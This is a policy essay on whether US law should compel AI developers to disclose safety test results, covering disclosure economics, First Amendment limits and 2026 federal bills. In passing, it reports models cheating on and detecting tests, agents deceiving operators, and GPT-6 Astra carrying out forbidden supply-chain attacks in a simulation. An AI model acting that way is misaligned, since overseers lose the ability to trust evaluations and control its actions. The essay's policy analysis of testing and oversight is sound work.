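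Boyan Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) examined what happens when disclosure is costly, as it usually is. Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay each company the score they expect it to have, and publishing costs 10. A company with score *t* ends up with *t* − 10 if it publishes, and with *t*/2 if it joins the silent companies below it. The two are equal when *t* is 20, so every company below 20 stays silent. Buyers correctly expect a silent company to score 10 on average, but they can't tell a 2 from a 19. The least safe fifth of the industry, which outsiders most need to know about, therefore stays hidden.

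Jovanovic did not conclude that the law should require companies to disclose. In his model, disclosure mostly moves sales from one seller to another, so requiring more of it wastes money. But the model assumes that a bad purchase harms only the buyer.

### Why the result is weaker for AI

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) added the possibility that a company has nothing to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the companies never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. Companies with bad results can now stay silent and be mistaken for untested ones. The silent group contains the untested companies, which would average 50, and the tested companies below some cut-off *t*, which average *t*/2. The cut-off equals the silent group's overall average, which works out to about 41. Even if only one company in ten is untested, tested companies scoring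 below 24 stay silent.

In Dye's model, who has a result is a matter of chance. A real company can choose not to run a test, which makes the problem worse. A law that requires companies to report only the assessments they have made, as California's does for internal use, still leaves them a reason not to test.

Harm to strangers weakens the result further. A bank that buys a model loses nothing when somebody else uses the same model to attack a hospital, so it won't pay much for protection against that. If buyers pay for only a quarter of each point of safety and disclosure costs 10, the cut-off rises from 20 to 80, because *t*/4 − 10 equals *t*/8 when *t* is 80. If they pay for a fifth or less, nobody publishes.

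Some of what companies do fits the theory. In the Stanford-led transparency index, developers that sell mainly to other businesses, the customers most likely to ask for information, disclosed more than the rest. But Google, OpenAI and xAI each launched a major model without a system card in 2025, so they evidently did not expect to lose many sales by staying silent. OpenAI also said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, which served as an innocent explanation for its silence, like the one in Dye's model.

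The theory also assumes that buyers can verify what a company publishes, but readers of a system card mostly can't. A law that only requires companies to publish would not fix this, because a compulsory statement can be as hard to check as a voluntary one.

### The case for voluntary arrangements

Officials can set up a voluntary scheme quickly. About a month after Britain's taskforce began, Rishi Sunak got leading companies to promise access to their models. Congress is much slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that parts of a bipartisan AI package left the House Science Committee in July and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the package, called the process "frustratingly slow". But officials can also undo an informal arrangement quickly. CAISI renegotiated its first two agreements within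 two years.

Supporters also expect companies that take part willingly to be more candid. OpenAI's work with the institutes in 2025 is the best evidence for this, because the company gave testers prototypes and internal guidance that a cautious lawyer might have withheld from a regulator. But companies choose whom to be candid with. Anthropic gave METR access to its files but sent Representative Greg Casar an incomplete answer.

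A law could protect some candour by limiting what officials may do with honest reports, as American aviation rules do. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. Airlines must still report accidents. A similar system for AI would require companies to report serious incidents and give some protection to those that volunteer near misses.

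A more serious problem is that the tests are immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, "rely on methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved it on its first attempt. Models also cheat on tests and sometimes recognise that they are being tested. If Congress had written a pass mark into law in January, it would probably have been useless by December.

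This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but it does little to justify letting companies withhold their results. Officials trying to improve a young science need more data from the companies, including data from failed tests.

Opponents also fear that voluntary testing will turn into licensing, and the past year gives them some support. The June order offered the government 30 days with a model on a voluntary basis and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Five months later, a House bill proposed making a 30-day review compulsory and letting officials extend it. But the bill followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents, so the voluntary scheme may have had little to do with it. Keeping the scheme voluntary also did not protect Anthropic from the export controls on Claude Fable 5.

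### Can the government make a company describe its own dangers?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in lawyers' advertisements, as long as the requirement was not unjustified or unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to apply that lenient standard to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded abortions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. The court thought these reports forced companies to take positions on contested questions.

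By these standards, a jailbreak success rate is a fact, while a statement that the remaining risk of catastrophe is acceptable looks more like an opinion. A law that made a company publish its own verdict on its model would therefore be the most vulnerable to challenge. Confidential filings are safer, since drug companies have long had to give regulators their trial results. Requiring a company to open its model to government testers compels access rather than a statement, though the company might still object to it as an unreasonable search. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, left the free-expression implications of a June 2026 federal draft for later work.

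The most common weakness of system cards is that they don't explain why the results show a model to be safe. Lawmakers face a trade-off in requiring that explanation, because it is what outsiders most need but also the part a court is most likely to treat as opinion.

### The case for compulsion

Companies can leave a voluntary scheme or take part on terms that suit them. Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index did not answer its survey, and METR needs Anthropic's consent to continue its investigation there beyond eight weeks.

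Compulsory rules can also miss some models. An American law can bind a Chinese developer only through its American business, but anyone can download an open-weight model, wherever its developer is. CAISI tests such models after release and doesn't need permission to do so.

Supporters of compulsion also argue that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. In the earlier example of a 30-day hold, a company that waited lost far more of its lead when its rival didn't wait too. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and xAI's founder agreed with Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". One answer is that a rule would also hold back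 their competitors. Trump's suspicion has some basis, though, since industry leaders can also gain from rules that newcomers find hard to meet.

Being careful about safety has not been ruinous for AI developers so far. Anthropic had the highest score in the AI Safety Index while building some of the most capable models. The pressure has had more effect on timing, with documents published late and an outside evaluator given three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

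Finally, governments know things that private testers don't. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, told an audience in November that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is right about weapons and the methods of foreign hackers. But CAISI's agreements already provide for voluntary classified testing, so his point supports having government testers, and supports compulsion only if a company turns them away.

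How much compulsion is justified depends on what the law requires. Companies can report incidents without mature testing methods and without delaying releases, and the theory predicts that those with the most to report will volunteer the least. Compulsory outside testing requires testers, who are scarce. Making companies wait for approval before a release requires tests good enough to justify refusing it, and the best tests so far are for hacking.

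### The federal bills

Four proposals before Congress in late 2026 divide these duties differently. In the table, the entry for the FRONTIER Act combines the July bill with changes that its Democratic sponsor was preparing in November. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. A dash means that the accounts named in this section do not settle that point about the bill.

| Bill | Who tests | What triggers a test | What the developer hands over | Power to block | State laws | Stage and start |
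|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | First release of a covered model, or release after a substantial change | The model, with information on its training, safety tests and planned deployment | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | — | Introduced 10 November; needs Commerce Department regulations first |
| FRONTIER Act, with revisions | Developers, checked by licensed private verifiers | The developer's size and how advanced its models are | Model cards, risk plans, incident reports and, in the revision, AI's part in building new models | Emergency orders against an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Overrides only less strict ones | Introduced 23 July; revision unfinished |
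| SAFE AI Act | Developers, with an outside check | Building frontier models | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Emergency power against a serious and immediate danger | States may go further | Outline of 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | — | Release of an advanced model | — | Release needs approval | — | Senate bill |

None of them has become law. If a bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

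Gottheimer wrote the American AI Security Act with Mike Lawler, a Republican. It would make the June order's voluntary review compulsory and extend it beyond hacking to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible extension of another 30. The extension would matter a great deal to a company that had just built the best model, because 60 days is longer than the seven weeks a leading model typically stays on top. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release its model. This protects the company from delays at an overworked agency, but a dangerous model could be released because the NSA had too few staff to review it in time.

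Like the June framework, the bill would not cover incidents during a company's own testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering them. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use, as well as its release.

### Who would check the checkers?

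The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to assess developers. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for these organisations rather than more money for CAISI, because the necessary tests don't exist yet and the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. It argues that a market of licensed verifiers would attract money and talent to the problem. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model and campaigns for it, likes that the bill sets a standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, without prescribing a method of testing.

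Developers might shop for the most lenient verifier, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice, but that might be too late if the failure is catastrophic. A few surprise retests by CAISI would expose a lenient verifier sooner.

Fathom also wants officials to have tools they can use before a catastrophe is imminent. This is a sensible criticism of emergency powers generally. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs of one simulation. A careful regulator would want the developer to fix that, but could hardly tell a court that disaster was imminent. If suspension is the only legal remedy, officials will either do nothing or look for another power they can use more broadly than intended.

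Anthropic's draft bill would make suspension even harder. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The draft bars every other agency from suspending models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a clause, since export controls had recently forced it to withdraw its best models. Still, a court hearing would give any developer the reasons for a suspension and a chance to reply, which the present system doesn't guarantee.

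The draft would also require evaluators, who are paid by the developers, to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the earlier June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state law made it harmful on balance. The revised FRONTIER Act would meet much of that objection by overriding only weaker state laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act take a similar position. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a Democrat, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste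 Maloy, says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

### Proposals of a different kind

Some lawmakers would keep testing voluntary but give the testers more information. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Rep. Whitesides, would let federal evaluators who have an agreement with a company request its internal figures on how much AI research its models do, including work that no human reviews. The office of Rep. Harrigan, a Republican co-sponsor, stresses that the bill creates no new mandates. The bill would fill a gap in CAISI's agreements, though a company that disliked the questions could decline to sign an agreement.

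Other proposals would require disclosure without testing. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give a federal commission a year to set disclosure requirements. A Senate measure described in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) would put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of enforcement. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Moran) would base its duties on capability thresholds that officials set by regulation and could presumably revise without a new law.

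In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill to make testing compulsory, partly to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for future oversight (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Energy Department would run the tests, and that any developer whose system crossed a computing threshold would have to take part. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has expertise that the Commerce Department lacks.

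A bill had already proposed compulsory review in December 2024. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarises the bill, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office and banned the deployment of risky models. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

The most restrictive proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause some advanced development, and create a department that would have to approve a qualifying model before a company could deploy it. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Testing plays a smaller part in this bill than in the others because no test result could make the banned systems legal.

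Senator Maria Cantwell's principles of 7 October are less drastic but may matter more, because she is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a system in which NIST sets standards, government and private testers examine models continuously, and independent auditors confirm that companies comply. An aide suggested that officials with security expertise might test models for weapons risks, while outside groups test whether agents deceive their operators. Unlike a single test before launch, continuous testing would also cover models that companies retrain after review.

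Cantwell's principles do not specify the penalties. They go well beyond a bill she had co-sponsored earlier in 2026, which would have given CAISI a basis in law and directed it to write voluntary standards.

Senate negotiators had meanwhile considered a bargain between the two camps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state laws.

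### What did the elections change?

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Cantwell would be expected to chair the Commerce Committee. Representative Lori Trahan may now move the FRONTIER Act forward without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not accepted her changes.

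The majority doesn't yet have a single plan. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed whether to override state laws or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. In the House, some incoming chairs were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Testing, national security and consumer protection already belong to different committees, so even supporters of a bill may disagree about who writes it.

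A bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join all the Democrats. That looks possible because Republicans co-sponsor the American AI Security Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act outline.

Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes. That would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and wants AI development slowed, doubts that strong rules could win that many votes at today's level of concern. Trump has not promised to veto every AI bill, and the head of his Super Intelligence Force has talked about mandatory incident reporting. But Trump has encouraged self-policing and objected to anything that might hold the industry back, so a compulsory wait before release is the duty he is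 least likely to sign into law.

Even if Congress overrode a veto, the president would still be in charge of the NSA and the Commerce Department, which would carry out the law. A reluctant administration could write the regulations slowly or rarely use a power to block. Duties that a court or a state attorney general can enforce would depend less on the administration's cooperation.

Wiblin lists several ways to work around a veto. Lawmakers could pass measures, perhaps including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, that have enough support in Congress to override one. They could attach funding for CAISI's successor, CAISSI, to a defence or spending bill that the president would find hard to reject. Senators could question or block nominees for jobs that involve AI.

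The new majority can compel some disclosure without passing a law. House and Senate committees can subpoena documents and make executives testify under oath, and the president can't veto a subpoena. Wiblin suggests asking whether companies have withheld safety test results because they were too embarrassing to publish. A committee could demand the evaluation files for a particular model, including the failed and repeated tests that a system card leaves out.

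Hearings are a poor substitute for a reporting law. A committee has to know roughly what to ask for, often finds out only after something has gone wrong, and may leak what it receives. If a company refuses to comply, criminal prosecution usually depends on the Justice Department, which the president controls. But the threat of a subpoena could make companies more open with everybody else, since they have less to gain by hiding an unflattering result if they expect Congress to see it.
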